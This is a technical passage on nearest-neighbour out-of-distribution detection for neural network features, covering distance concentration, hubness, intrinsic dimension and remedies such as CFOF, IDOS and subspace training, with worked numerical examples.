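*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation. It adds a domain filter, which checks whether an image comes from the same general domain as the training data, to a neighbour detector. With one DINOv2-based network, the filter cut FPR95 from 25.4% to 3.2% on images from other domains, but FPR95 rose from 61.9% to 65.2% on images from the same domain. The filter recovers information about the domain but doesn't solve the harder problem of detecting new classes within it.

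Features can differ even between networks with the same design and training data. In the radar experiment in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, the four networks flagged very different shares of the same images, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Anyone who retrains a network therefore has to rebuild the reference set, recalibrate the threshold and measure detection again. The best k may change too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares detectors on 56 ImageNet networks with different training recipes, warns that default settings usually come from networks trained with a plain recipe and can bias comparisons on other networks.

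### Does it help to compress the classes?

Sun and colleagues credit their results partly to compact classes. If the normal images of a class lie close together, their neighbour distances are small and a low threshold accepts them, so more of the feature space is classed as anomalous. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) also finds that compact, well-separated classes generally improve OOD detection. But this compactness makes the features less useful for new tasks, so the paper's method encourages it in one part of the network and discourages it in another.

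The extreme case is neural collapse, in which long training pulls all the training features of a class towards a single point. If the collapse were complete, the neighbour distance would equal the distance to the nearest class mean, for any k up to the size of the class, so the stored examples would provide no information beyond the class means. Detection would depend entirely on where the network maps unfamiliar images, and those it maps close to the class means would look normal.

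*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that adding CenterLoss, which compresses each class by penalising the distance between feature vectors and their class centre, improved a CIFAR-10 network's classification accuracy but lowered its average AUROC for OOD detection from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray argues that overly tight clusters narrow the margins between classes and distort the covariance matrix. A distorted covariance matrix affects Mahalanobis distance, which Ray used, but not plain neighbour distances, so the result may not carry over to them.

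Ray also reports 89.67% for the neighbour distance, but the comparison is unfair. His detector includes a small network trained on some of the house-number images as examples of OOD inputs, and other house-number images form one of the three test collections. The neighbour detector had no such examples.

These findings are compatible. CenterLoss only pulls each class together, whereas contrastive training also pushes different classes apart. Neither guarantees that an unfamiliar image will land between classes, and a training loss that uses only normal images cannot directly ensure this.

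### Editing the stored features

A less demanding option is to change the reference set instead of the network. Liu and colleagues found that extreme values in the stored features can lie closer to new classes than to normal images, so their feature bank enhancement limits these values. For each coordinate, it computes the mean over all stored vectors and a cut-off distance from that mean that covers a chosen percentage of them. It moves any stored value beyond the cut-off to the cut-off, and leaves new inputs unchanged.

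If a coordinate has a mean of 0 and a cut-off of 2, a stored value of 5 becomes 2. Its distance to a normal input at 0.5 falls from 4.5 to 1.5, while its distance to an OOD input at 4 rises from 1 to 2. Judged by distance to this stored example, the OOD input used to look more normal than the normal input, but now it looks less normal.

On ImageNet, this edit lowered the neighbour method's FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points, from 30.40% to about 24.75%. Results on Textures, which were already good, stayed the same or improved slightly. The paper's best average over five collections, 25.29%, came from adding the edit to NNGuide rather than to plain neighbour distances. NNGuide combines neighbours with the classifier's outputs and already scored 27.88% without the edit.

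Liu and colleagues support the edit with a simulation in which normal data has Gaussian values and OOD values are more spread out around the same centre. Real classes can break this assumption. If a coordinate is strongly active for only one class out of 1,000, the other 99.9% of stored values are near zero, so a cut-off that covers 95% of stored values clips the whole class. New images of that class are not clipped, so they are farther from their own stored examples than before. The improved averages suggest that such losses are smaller than the gains on ImageNet, but normal images of some classes can trigger more false alarms even when the average improves.

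## Why do neighbour distances lose contrast in high dimensions?

The image networks in the last section produce feature vectors of 512 to 2,048 numbers. With so many coordinates, distances can become nearly equal, which is called distance concentration. Even large differences in density then barely change a neighbour distance. A few stored examples, called hubs, can also become neighbours of very many other points. These effects, often grouped together as the "curse of dimensionality", have different causes and affect the three neighbour scores differently.

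### The nearest and the farthest example

In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) compare an input's distances to its nearest and farthest stored points. For a chosen margin ε, they call a search unstable if most stored points are less than 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest one.

Their theorem concerns n stored points and an input drawn independently of them, in d dimensions. Let D be the distance from the input to a random stored point. If, for some fixed power p > 0,

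Var(D^p / E[D^p]) → 0 as d → ∞,

then for every ε > 0,

P(D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min) → 1.

The condition means that the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average as d grows. Any one distance is then almost certainly close to the average. Because n stays fixed, all n distances are close to the average at once, including the smallest and the largest. A reference set that grew fast enough with d could avoid this.

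Independent coordinates with the same distribution were already known to meet the condition. Beyer and colleagues show that it also holds in less obvious cases, such as when every coordinate is correlated with all the others and each new one varies more than the last. It holds too when the i-th coordinate has variance 1/i, so that each coordinate tends to add less to the distance than the one before. The condition fails if all coordinates are copies of one another, because the points then lie on a line and adding more copies multiplies every distance by the same factor.

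The theorem doesn't specify how many dimensions are too many, so the paper also reports simulations with a million stored points and 1,000 inputs. With independent uniform coordinates, the farthest point was on average about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension. In ten dimensions this ratio was about a million times smaller, and in twenty it was only 4. Correlated coordinates gave almost the same results. Points on a flat plane kept the contrast of two-dimensional data, even when 100 coordinates described them.

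The effect can appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions according to the paper's abstract, or 10 to 20 according to its discussion of the simulations. There is no sharp boundary, since a ratio of 4 may be enough for some uses.

They also tested colour histograms of about 13,500 images, each reduced to 64 numbers. For 15% of inputs, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour. For 50% of inputs, at least half lay within three times the distance to the tenth neighbour. This contrast is poor compared with two or three dimensions, but much better than 64 independent normal coordinates would give. With those, half of the images would typically lie within only 1.4 times the nearest distance.

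### Distances between normally distributed points

The effect is easy to calculate for two random points x and y whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. In each coordinate, the difference x_i − y_i has mean 0 and variance 2. Its square has mean 2 and variance 8.
2. Adding up d such squares gives a squared distance with mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d).
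3. The distance itself is therefore about √(2d). Near that value, a small change in the squared distance changes the distance by 1/(2√(2d)) times as much, so the standard deviation of the distance is about √(8d) / (2√(2d)) = 1.

The average distance keeps growing with d, while the spread stays near 1.

| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation | Spread relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
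| 2 | 1.77 | 0.93 | 52% |
| 10 | 4.36 | 0.99 | 23% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| 2,048 | 64.0 | 1.00 | 1.6% |

Other distributions give a different constant. For independent coordinates with standard deviation σ and kurtosis κ, a measure of how heavy the tails are, the spread is about σ√(κ + 1)/2. A normal distribution has κ = 3, and a uniform distribution has κ = 1.8. Heavier tails preserve more contrast, but the relative spread still falls as 1/√d.

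The loss of contrast affects the radius count most directly. Suppose the reference set holds 50,000 such points with 2,048 coordinates. The distances from a typical normal input to these points average 64, with a standard deviation of 0.87, which is less than 1 because the input is now fixed. The expected counts are roughly as follows.

| Radius | Examples inside |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0 |
| 61 | 14 |
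| 62 | 530 |
| 63 | 6,300 |
| 64 | 25,000 |
| 65 | 44,000 |
| 66 | 49,500 |
| 67 | nearly all 50,000 |

Only a narrow range of radii gives useful counts, and a small change in the scale of the features is enough to put a fixed radius outside that range. If a retrained network produces features that are 5% larger, the count within a radius of 64 falls from 25,000 to about 11. In two dimensions, the same change would remove about 9% of the examples from a small circle.

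The k-th distance avoids this problem. For k = 50, it is about 61.3. A radius count with r = 61.3 and a limit of 50 neighbours would make the same decisions. Concentration therefore makes the radius harder to choose, but it doesn't make the count less informative at the right radius.

Concentration also makes the k-th and summed distances rank inputs almost identically. The nearest example is about 60.4 away and the fiftieth 61.3, so the mean of the fifty distances is within 1.5% of the fiftieth.

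Approximate search is riskier here. A search that guarantees only a neighbour at most 10% farther than the true nearest one could return any point within a distance of 66.5, and about 99.8% of the reference set is that close. Beyer and colleagues warn that approximation can make the loss of contrast worse.

### Does lower contrast mean worse detection?

Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, point out that the theorem concerns a ratio. The gap between the farthest and the nearest point need not shrink, even though it becomes small relative to the distances themselves. They studied the family of distances

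(|x₁ − y₁|^p + … + |x_d − y_d|^p)^(1/p),

which gives Euclidean distance for p = 2 and Manhattan distance, the plain sum of the differences, for p = 1. For independent coordinates, they proved that the expected gap changes as d^(1/p − 1/2).

| Distance | Typical distance | Gap between farthest and nearest | Gap relative to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan (p = 1) | grows as d | grows as √d | shrinks as 1/√d |
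| Euclidean (p = 2) | grows as √d | approaches a constant | shrinks as 1/√d |
| p = 3 | grows as d^(1/3) | shrinks as d^(−1/6) | shrinks as 1/√d |

Hinneburg and colleagues conclude that searches with p = 3 or more are meaningless in high dimensions, while Manhattan and Euclidean distances may still be informative. The absolute gap is weak evidence for this conclusion, because it depends on how the distances are scaled. Dividing every Manhattan distance by d gives the average difference per coordinate, which ranks all points the same way, but the gap then shrinks as d increases instead of growing. The relative gap shrinks at the same rate for every p.

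The relative gap doesn't determine detection either. Subtracting 60 from every score makes the contrast look much better but leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged. *CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) proves that the classic distance-based scores concentrate, meaning that as d grows, nearly all points get scores within any chosen percentage of one another. In its simulations with 1,000 points and k = 50, the average of a neighbour-distance score rose with dimension while its spread stayed limited. A detector can work despite this concentration if anomalies score higher than normal inputs by more than the normal inputs' scores differ from one another.

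How well neighbour distances detect an anomaly in high dimensions depends on how it differs from normal data. In the example with normally distributed coordinates, the k-th distance of normal inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.5, however many coordinates there are. Suppose an anomaly is five standard deviations from the mean in one coordinate and ordinary in all the others. With a large reference set, the k-th distance detects it with an AUROC above 99.9% in ten dimensions, about 89% in 100 and about 60% in 2,048. The unusual coordinate adds the same amount to the squared distance in each case, but the random variation from the other coordinates grows with the number of dimensions. The summed distance and the radius count fail in the same way, even when the radius is well chosen. Anomalies that differ in many coordinates are much less affected.

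### Large density differences, small distance differences

The density estimate from earlier is proportional to k/(n r_k^d), so the k-th distance r_k is proportional to (k/(nf))^(1/d), where f is the density. A thousandfold drop in density multiplies r_k by 1000^(1/d).

| Dimensions | Factor by which r_k grows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.07 |
| 512 | 1.014 |

The summed distance grows by the same factor because each of its terms does. The radius count still falls a thousandfold in any dimension, provided the ball initially holds enough examples. But the expected count is proportional to r^d, so a radius 1% too large raises it by 2% in two dimensions and multiplies it by 163 in 512 dimensions.

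A 1.4% difference in distance can still be enough to rank two inputs correctly, because the sampling noise also shrinks as the dimension grows. With k = 50, the density estimate is typically off by 14%, but in 512 dimensions this corresponds to an error of only 0.03% in r_k. Errors that don't shrink with dimension are more dangerous. If compressed storage or a slightly different crop of a photograph changes the distance by 1.4%, the score shifts as much as it would from a thousandfold change in density.

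Density differences between ordinary inputs also grow with dimension. In the normal example with 2,048 coordinates, an input whose distance from the centre is one standard deviation above average is still ordinary, but the density there is about 10¹⁴ times lower than at the average distance. A thousandfold drop in density is small by comparison, so the table alone doesn't show that neighbour distances fail.

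The number of examples needed is a more serious problem. The table also applies to the size of the reference set, so a thousand times as many examples would divide r_k by only 1.014 in 512 dimensions. Halving r_k with k fixed takes 2^d times as many examples, or 4 times as many in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten and about 10³⁰ in a hundred.

*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) illustrates this with 50,000 points spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each of 2,048 dimensions. A cube that holds ten of them must have sides of about 0.9958, so it spans almost the full range of every coordinate. In 20 dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.5 would hold ten points only if the whole space contained about 10 million.

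Averaging over a ball that large biases the density estimate. In the normal example, the formula predicts that the fiftieth-neighbour distance increases by about 0.97 for an input one standard deviation farther from the centre, but the actual increase is about 0.5. The ranking is still correct here, but on less regular data the same averaging can hide a local gap between two groups.

Ghosal and colleagues try to connect this estimation error to OOD detection. They compare the average estimated density in the region where normal data are dense with the average outside it, and prove that the difference is at least

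Δ − O((k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√k),

where Δ is the true difference. As d grows, the first error term approaches 1. They infer that the estimated difference probably vanishes if Δ stays roughly constant, making the two regions indistinguishable. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it gives only a lower bound. When the bound is weak, the actual difference may be small or large.

### Why some points become everybody's neighbour

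Being a near neighbour isn't always mutual. A remote farmhouse's nearest neighbour may be a house in a village, while that house has many closer neighbours. Let O_k(x) be the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has k nearest neighbours, so the average of O_k over a dataset is k. A hub is a point whose O_k is far above k, and an antihub is a point whose O_k is zero or close to it.

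Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured how unequal these counts are by their skewness,

E[(O_k − μ)³] / σ³,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few values are very high. They generated 10,000 points with independent coordinates and used k = 5.

| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform coordinates | Skewness, normal coordinates |
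|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

Hubs form because some points lie closer to the centre of the data than others. In any number of dimensions, a central point is closer on average to all the rest. Radovanović and colleagues prove that for normally distributed data this advantage eventually grows with dimension. For a point two standard deviations closer to the centre than average, the advantage is about 0.6 in three dimensions, and in a hundred dimensions it is nearly 1. In three dimensions this hardly affects which points are neighbours, because a point's nearest neighbours are the few that happen to be close to it. In high dimensions no points are close by and all the others are at nearly the same distance, so an advantage of 1 places the central point among the nearest neighbours of a great many points.

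A formula that Angiulli uses for very high dimensions shows how strong this is. For normal coordinates it becomes

O_k(x) ≈ n Φ((√6 Φ⁻¹(k/n) − √2 z) / 2),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t. The number z is how many standard deviations the squared distance of x from the centre lies above average. With n = 10,000 and k = 5, a point at the average distance (z = 0) is on only 0.28 lists on average. A point with z = −2 is on about 44, and one with z = −3 on about 280.

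The first problem for outlier detection is antihubs, which lie far from the centre and therefore from all other points. The k-th distance and the summed distance rank them as the strongest outliers. Radovanović and colleagues computed fifth-neighbour distances for 10,000 uniformly distributed points, none of which was an anomaly. The highest and lowest distances both grew with dimension, as did the difference between them.

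Radovanović and colleagues use this result to argue that the real problem in high dimensions is that some ordinary points look like strong outliers. This challenges a common view, which *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* also puts forward, that concentration leaves all points in almost equally sparse regions and so makes them hard to tell apart. The two views are compatible, since scores can become more similar in percentage terms while the absolute gap between them widens. If the user sets the threshold on held-out normal data, antihubs raise the threshold instead of pushing the false alarm rate above its target, so real anomalies need higher scores to be flagged.

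Anomalies near the centre have the opposite problem, because they look too normal. Suppose an input lies exactly at the centre of the 50,000 normal points with 2,048 coordinates. Its fiftieth neighbour is about 43 away, compared with 61.3 for a typical normal input, so the k-th distance makes it look exceptionally normal. So do the summed distance and the radius count, since all 50,000 examples lie within 62. Yet normal inputs are about 45 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so one would practically never appear there. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it is so small that it contains almost no data.

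Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs don't occur when neighbours are defined as points within a fixed radius of each other. Being a neighbour is then mutual, so a point can't be on many lists while its own list is empty. But the radius count is still higher for central points. In the normal example, the count within 62 is about 530 for a typical input, 2,100 for an input one standard deviation closer to the centre, and 100 for an input one standard deviation farther away.

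Hubs also make many scores depend on the same few stored examples. If a hub's feature vector is corrupted, the error can affect the neighbour lists of hundreds of inputs. Each k-th distance score usually changes little when the other candidates are almost equally far away, but the errors don't average out across inputs because they share a source. Methods that score anomalies by low O_k fare worse. Angiulli shows that in high dimensions they give most of the dataset nearly the same score, at a level that marks a point as an outlier.

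Hubs also appear in real data, but they are usually weaker than in simulations with the same number of coordinates. Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 datasets with k = 10. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of attributes and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. They also shuffled the values within each attribute, which preserves each attribute's distribution but removes the relationships between attributes. Hubs became much stronger in most of the high-dimensional datasets. In one with 216 attributes, skewness rose from 0.83 to 5.49.

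## When do neighbour scores still work in high dimensions, and what helps?

Sun and colleagues' detectors work on feature vectors of 512 and 2,048 numbers. If the coordinates were independent, there would be little contrast between distances at these lengths. Coordinates in real data depend on one another, which helps explain why neighbour distances remain useful.

### Shared factors preserve contrast

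Beyer and colleagues proved that contrast disappears when the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average. Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful: A Converse Theorem and Implications*, prove the converse. They measure the spread by the relative variance of the distance D,

RV = Var(D^p) / (E[D^p])²,

and show that if contrast vanishes as the number of coordinates grows, RV must tend to zero. If RV doesn't tend to zero, contrast therefore survives however many coordinates there are.

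The theorem assumes a sample large enough that the expected value of D^p lies between the smallest and largest sampled values. The proof also needs the unstated condition that very rare, distant points do not dominate the variance. For example, if one point in a million lies a thousand times as far away as the others, RV is about 1 for p = 1, but a sample of 100 points will almost never show any contrast.

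Their main example avoids this problem. In it, a few hidden factors influence many coordinates, much as the brightness of a scene influences thousands of pixels. With one factor y, coordinate i is

x_i = a_i y + δ_i,

where a_i is the factor's influence and δ_i is independent noise. For squared Euclidean distance, RV then tends to

Var(y²) / (E[y²] + R)²,

where R is the total noise variance divided by the sum of the squared a_i. Suppose that y and the noise are standard normal, and that a_i is 1 for relevant coordinates and 0 for the rest. In very high dimensions, the squared distance between two random points has the following spread.

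| Share of coordinates that are relevant | Standard deviation relative to average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 71% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 10% | 13% |

With 2,048 independent coordinates, the figure is 3%. Contrast persists if the number of relevant coordinates grows in proportion to the total. If only ten are relevant, adding noisy coordinates eventually destroys the contrast. Classifier features probably resemble the first case, because an image's class affects many activations at once.

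Durrant and Kabán also argue that the number of hidden factors need not be small, and in one simulation contrast survived with up to 1,000 of them. This is less surprising than it sounds. For normally distributed data, RV equals 2/D_eff, where

D_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

and the λs are the variances along the data's principal directions. In the simulation, every factor had only positive coefficients, drawn at random between 0 and 3. A single direction therefore held about three quarters of the variance, and D_eff was below 2. When Durrant and Kabán instead gave independent factors perpendicular directions, contrast disappeared as the number of factors grew.

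They found a similar difference between gene measurements and text, which they suggest helps explain why text is easier to classify. In a dataset of 25 cancer samples with 9,857 gene measurements each, half of the other samples lay within 1.3 times the nearest-neighbour distance of every sample. Distances between documents were much more spread out, even with 13,649 coordinates. But the three gene datasets had only 25 to 72 samples, and having few samples reduces contrast by itself because the nearest neighbour is rarely very close.

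### Measuring intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data vary locally. The positions of cars on a winding road have two map coordinates, but near any point they vary in only one direction, along the road.

Neighbour distances can reveal this number. In m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the m-th power of its radius, so the number of examples inside it should too. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, give the resulting formula for two balls around the same point. With neighbour counts k₁ and k₂ in place of volumes, it becomes

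m ≈ ln(k₂/k₁) / ln(r_{k₂}/r_{k₁}).

If a point's tenth neighbour is at distance 0.10 and its fortieth at 0.20, the estimated local intrinsic dimension is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. If the fortieth is at 0.115 instead, the estimate is about 10. The formula doesn't use the number of coordinates. The exact value at the point is the limit of r F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero, where F(r) is the share of the distribution within distance r of the point.

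Two distances give a noisy estimate. von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015), in *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, use all k of them:

m ≈ −k / (ln(r_1/r_k) + ln(r_2/r_k) + … + ln(r_k/r_k)).

This gives 0.8, 11.2 and 2.2 for points A, B and C in the earlier table. B gets the highest value because its distances (4, 4, 5, 5, 5) are nearly equal, as they would be in high dimensions. Five distances are far too few for a reliable estimate, and von Brünken and colleagues recommend about 100.

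The estimate also tends to be too low when the true dimension is high. In the earlier example with 2,048 independent normal coordinates, the nearest of 50,000 examples was about 60.4 away and the fiftieth 61.3, which gives an estimated dimension of roughly 260 instead of 2,048. The formula assumes that the neighbours lie within a very small ball, but the data contain no close neighbours.

In a set of object photographs with 612 colour and edge features, von Brünken and colleagues found intrinsic dimensions typically below 5 for normal images and between 10 and 20 for outliers. In a set of product reviews with 10,000 coordinates, most intrinsic dimensions were also between 10 and 20.

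*GICDM* (2026) measured hubs in the image features of several neural networks. With DINOv2's 1,024 coordinates on ImageNet, about 10% of images were not among the five nearest neighbours of any other image. By Angiulli's formula from the last section, that share would be more than half if the coordinates were independent and normal. This is indirect evidence that DINOv2's features vary in far fewer than 1,024 directions, although they still have hubs.

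If normal features vary in 15 directions, a thousandfold drop in density increases the k-th neighbour distance by 58%, compared with 1.4% in 512 directions. Extra examples also reduce this distance more than they do in 512 directions, though halving it still takes about 33,000 times as many examples.

An OOD input can also lie off the surface that contains the normal data. Its neighbour distance then can't fall below its distance from that surface, however large the reference set, while the distances for normal inputs keep shrinking as examples are added. Neighbour scores can therefore work well even when they estimate density poorly.

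### Relevant and irrelevant coordinates

Extra coordinates can help or harm detection, depending on whether the anomaly differs in them. Suppose normal inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, and an anomaly is shifted by one standard deviation in each relevant coordinate. With a large reference set, the k-th neighbour distance has roughly the following AUROC.

| Total coordinates | All relevant | Only ten relevant |
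|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 87% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 68% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 56% |

Each relevant coordinate adds 1 to the average squared distance from the centre. If all d coordinates are relevant, this signal grows as d, while the random variation grows only as √d. If only ten are relevant, the signal stays at 10 and the growing variation eventually hides it, as happened with the earlier anomaly that had a single unusual coordinate. Yet the relative contrast between normal points falls in the same way in both cases.

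In *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010) show the same effect with groups of points. They generated 10,000 points in 100 clusters, with 10 to 640 coordinates. Each cluster had its own mean and spread in each relevant coordinate, and the irrelevant coordinates were uniform noise. For each point, they ranked all the others by distance and measured how well the ranking put members of the point's own cluster first.

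At 640 dimensions, the clusters were easy to separate when every coordinate was relevant, but the average AUROC was below 60% when only ten were. In both series, the gap between the nearest and farthest distances shrank relative to the nearest distance. The experiment tests whether neighbours come from the right cluster rather than whether outliers get high scores, but a neighbour score depends on finding the right neighbours.

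In OOD detection, which coordinates are relevant depends on the anomaly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the coordinates that separated cats from airplanes and trucks did little to separate cats from dogs, so adding more coordinates of that kind wouldn't help tell cats from dogs.

### Training the network to use fewer features

Ghosal and colleagues tested a remedy directly on neural network features. Their method, subspace nearest neighbours, changes how the classifier is trained:

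1. For each class, multiply every feature by the weight that the last layer gives it for that class.
2. Keep only the s largest products and add them up to get the output for the class.
3. Train the network on these outputs with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
4. At test time, scale the feature vectors to length 1 and compute the k-th neighbour distance as usual.

If the products for a class are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 and s is 2, the output is 5 instead of the usual 4.5. Each image and class can use a different set of features, so "screen" might count towards both a laptop and a television.

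| Normal data and OOD images | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, subspace training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, six OOD collections | 47.21 | 31.25 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN scenes only | 66.09 | 24.43 |
| CIFAR-10, six OOD collections | 18.50 | 14.99 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD | 58.34 | 50.10 |

The drop of almost 42 points on LSUN is much larger than the average improvement. In the hardest test, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the energy score on the ordinary network reached 50.64%. This differs from 50.10% by less than the variation Ghosal and colleagues report between training runs.

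The distance in step 4 still uses all 342 of the network's features, so the improvement must come from how training arranged the features rather than from measuring distances in fewer coordinates. The choice of features also matters. Training on random subsets instead gave an FPR95 of 42.21% and an AUROC of 84.97% on CIFAR-100, slightly below the 85.27% AUROC of ordinary training. With the least relevant features, FPR95 rose to 63.96%.

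Keeping a quarter of the features for each class worked best. Keeping 5% worked less well, but still better than ordinary training. The weaker result at 5% fits the paper's point that too small a subspace loses information needed to recognise OOD inputs. The method also improved results on 100 ImageNet classes. Its main drawback is that it requires retraining the classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has only a trained network.

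### Projection and whitening

Projection and whitening can be applied to the features of a trained network. Projection keeps only some directions, usually those in which normal data vary most. Whitening keeps every direction but rescales them all to equal variance. Each method makes some anomalies easier to find and others harder.

In this example, 50,000 stored examples have 500 independent normal coordinates, ten with a standard deviation of 10 and 490 with a standard deviation of 1. One anomaly lies 5 from the mean in a coordinate with standard deviation 1, and another lies 30 from the mean in a coordinate with standard deviation 10. The distance to the 50th neighbour gives roughly these AUROCs.

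| Distances measured in | Anomaly in a narrow coordinate | Anomaly in a wide coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| all 500 coordinates, unscaled | 55% | 90% |
| all 500, whitened | 70% | 57% |
| the ten wide coordinates only | 50% | 90% |

Whitening makes the narrow coordinates count as much as the wide ones. This raises D_eff from 22 to 500, which reduces contrast, but it still makes the first anomaly easier to detect. Projection removes that anomaly's only unusual coordinate. Neither transformation helps in every case, and the choice depends on whether anomalies are more likely to break a pattern that normal data follow closely or to lie too far out in a direction where normal data already vary.

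### Comparing lists of neighbours

Shared-neighbour measures replace the distance between two points with the overlap between their lists of neighbours. If x and y each have a list of s nearest neighbours, their similarity is

(number of points on both lists) / s.

Two points that share 60 of their 100 nearest neighbours have a similarity of 0.6, or a distance of 0.4. This measure depends only on the ranking of the original distances, so it doesn't matter if those distances are all within a few percent of one another.

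Houle and colleagues found that these measures ranked members of the same cluster better than Euclidean distance did, provided that Euclidean distance already separated the clusters to some extent. Lists with about as many entries as the cluster had members generally worked well, though even longer lists worked best on images of handwritten digits. On a set of object photographs, the measures improved the ranking only minimally because Euclidean distance already separated the objects well.

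Good clustering doesn't guarantee good anomaly detection. An out-of-distribution input can lie far outside a cluster and still share many neighbours with the points on the cluster's nearest edge. Neighbour lists don't record the input's distance from the cluster, which may be the clearest sign that it is anomalous.

SOD, a method for finding outliers in subspaces, keeps some of this information. It uses shared neighbours to choose comparison points, then measures how far the input deviates from them in the coordinates where those points have similar values. In von Brünken and colleagues' tests, SOD had a very good AUROC on object photographs but did poorly on music recordings.

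### Asking who counts the input as a neighbour

Reverse-neighbour scores count how many other points have x among their k nearest neighbours. ODIN (unrelated to the classifier score of the same name) treats a low count O_k(x) as a sign that x is an outlier. This method fails in high dimensions because most counts are near zero.

Angiulli avoids these ties by fixing the count and letting the length of the lists vary. His score, CFOF (Concentration Free Outlier Factor), is

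CFOF(x) = the smallest k/n for which at least ρn points have x among their k nearest neighbours.

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, x must appear on ten lists. If that happens when every list holds 20 points, CFOF is 0.02. If the lists have to grow to 400, it is 0.4. (Angiulli counts each point as its own first neighbour.)

He proves that for independent coordinates with the same distribution and kurtosis κ, the score in very high dimensions is approximately

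CFOF(x) ≈ Φ((z√(κ − 1) + 2Φ⁻¹(ρ)) / √(κ + 3)),

where z is again how many standard deviations the squared distance of x from the centre lies above average. The dimension d doesn't appear, so the scores don't concentrate as d grows, as long as κ is greater than 1. For normal coordinates and ρ = 0.01, a point with z = 0 scores 0.03 and one with z = 3 scores 0.43. In 2,048 dimensions, the k-th distance of the second point is only about 2% larger.

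CFOF is still no better than the k-th distance at detecting anomalies in such data. Angiulli also shows that both scores increase with z in very high dimensions, so they rank the points identically, have the same AUROC, and can flag the same inputs with suitable thresholds. CFOF's scores are more spread out, which makes them easier to read.

CFOF can rank points differently from k-th distances when the data contain several clusters. If one cluster is a copy of another at half the scale, k-th distances are twice as large in the wider cluster, so most of the reported outliers come from it. CFOF depends only on distance rankings, so it selects corresponding points from both clusters. This requires well-separated clusters with at least ρn points each. The adjustment can hide anomalies if a sparse region is in fact more suspicious than a dense one.

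Angiulli reports that on labelled data CFOF is likely to have settings that rank outliers better than other methods. Finding those settings requires labels, so this is weaker evidence than good results with ρ fixed in advance.

### Allowing for local dimension

The same increase in neighbour distance corresponds to a larger drop in density in regions of higher dimension. If an input's neighbours are all 20% farther away than usual, its k-th distance is 20% larger whatever the dimension, but the density is lower by a factor of about 1.4 (1.2²) in two dimensions and about 38 (1.2²⁰) in twenty.

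The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, but it doesn't account for local dimension. Anderberg and colleagues correct this with dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), which compares a point's k-th distance with those of its neighbours and uses the estimated local dimension to turn the distance ratios into density ratios.

On more than 800 synthetic and real datasets, DAO significantly outperformed LOF, simplified LOF and the k-th distance. Its advantage was largest where intrinsic dimension varied widely within a dataset. But the correction depends heavily on the dimension estimate. If the true dimension is 20, estimates of 18 and 22 would turn a 20% increase in distance into density ratios of 27 and 55.

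Von Brünken and colleagues use estimated dimension as the anomaly score. The members of a nearby cluster are all at about the same distance from an outlier, so the outlier's estimated dimension is high. Their score, IDOS, multiplies the estimate for x by the average of 1/m over its neighbours, where m is each neighbour's estimated dimension. If the neighbours of A, B and C all have dimension 2, the three points score 0.4, 5.6 and 1.1, and only B stands out.

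Experiments compared IDOS with LOF, SOD and an angle-based method on image, music, review and news datasets. On the news data, which had 107,756 coordinates, IDOS used angles instead of Euclidean distances. It placed 581 of the 720 outliers in its top 720 and reached an AUROC of 99.67%. LOF also had a fairly high AUROC but placed far fewer outliers at the top.

IDOS didn't perform best on the object photographs, where each normal cluster had only 72 images. Estimating dimension requires many neighbours from the same cluster, and the best result on the news data used 5,000. The researchers also created the outliers themselves, often by mixing material from different groups, and didn't test the plain k-th distance. The results therefore don't show that IDOS would outperform that distance on features from a neural network.

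*SupLID* (2025) uses local intrinsic dimension to guide OOD detection in semantic segmentation, where a neural network assigns a class to every pixel.

### Correcting for hubs

Hub reduction tries to stop a few stored examples from appearing on too many neighbour lists. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the methods into centring and scaling. Centring methods spread the data more evenly, so that fewer examples benefit from a central position. Scaling methods adjust the distance to each stored example, so that an example close to everything is selected as a neighbour less often.

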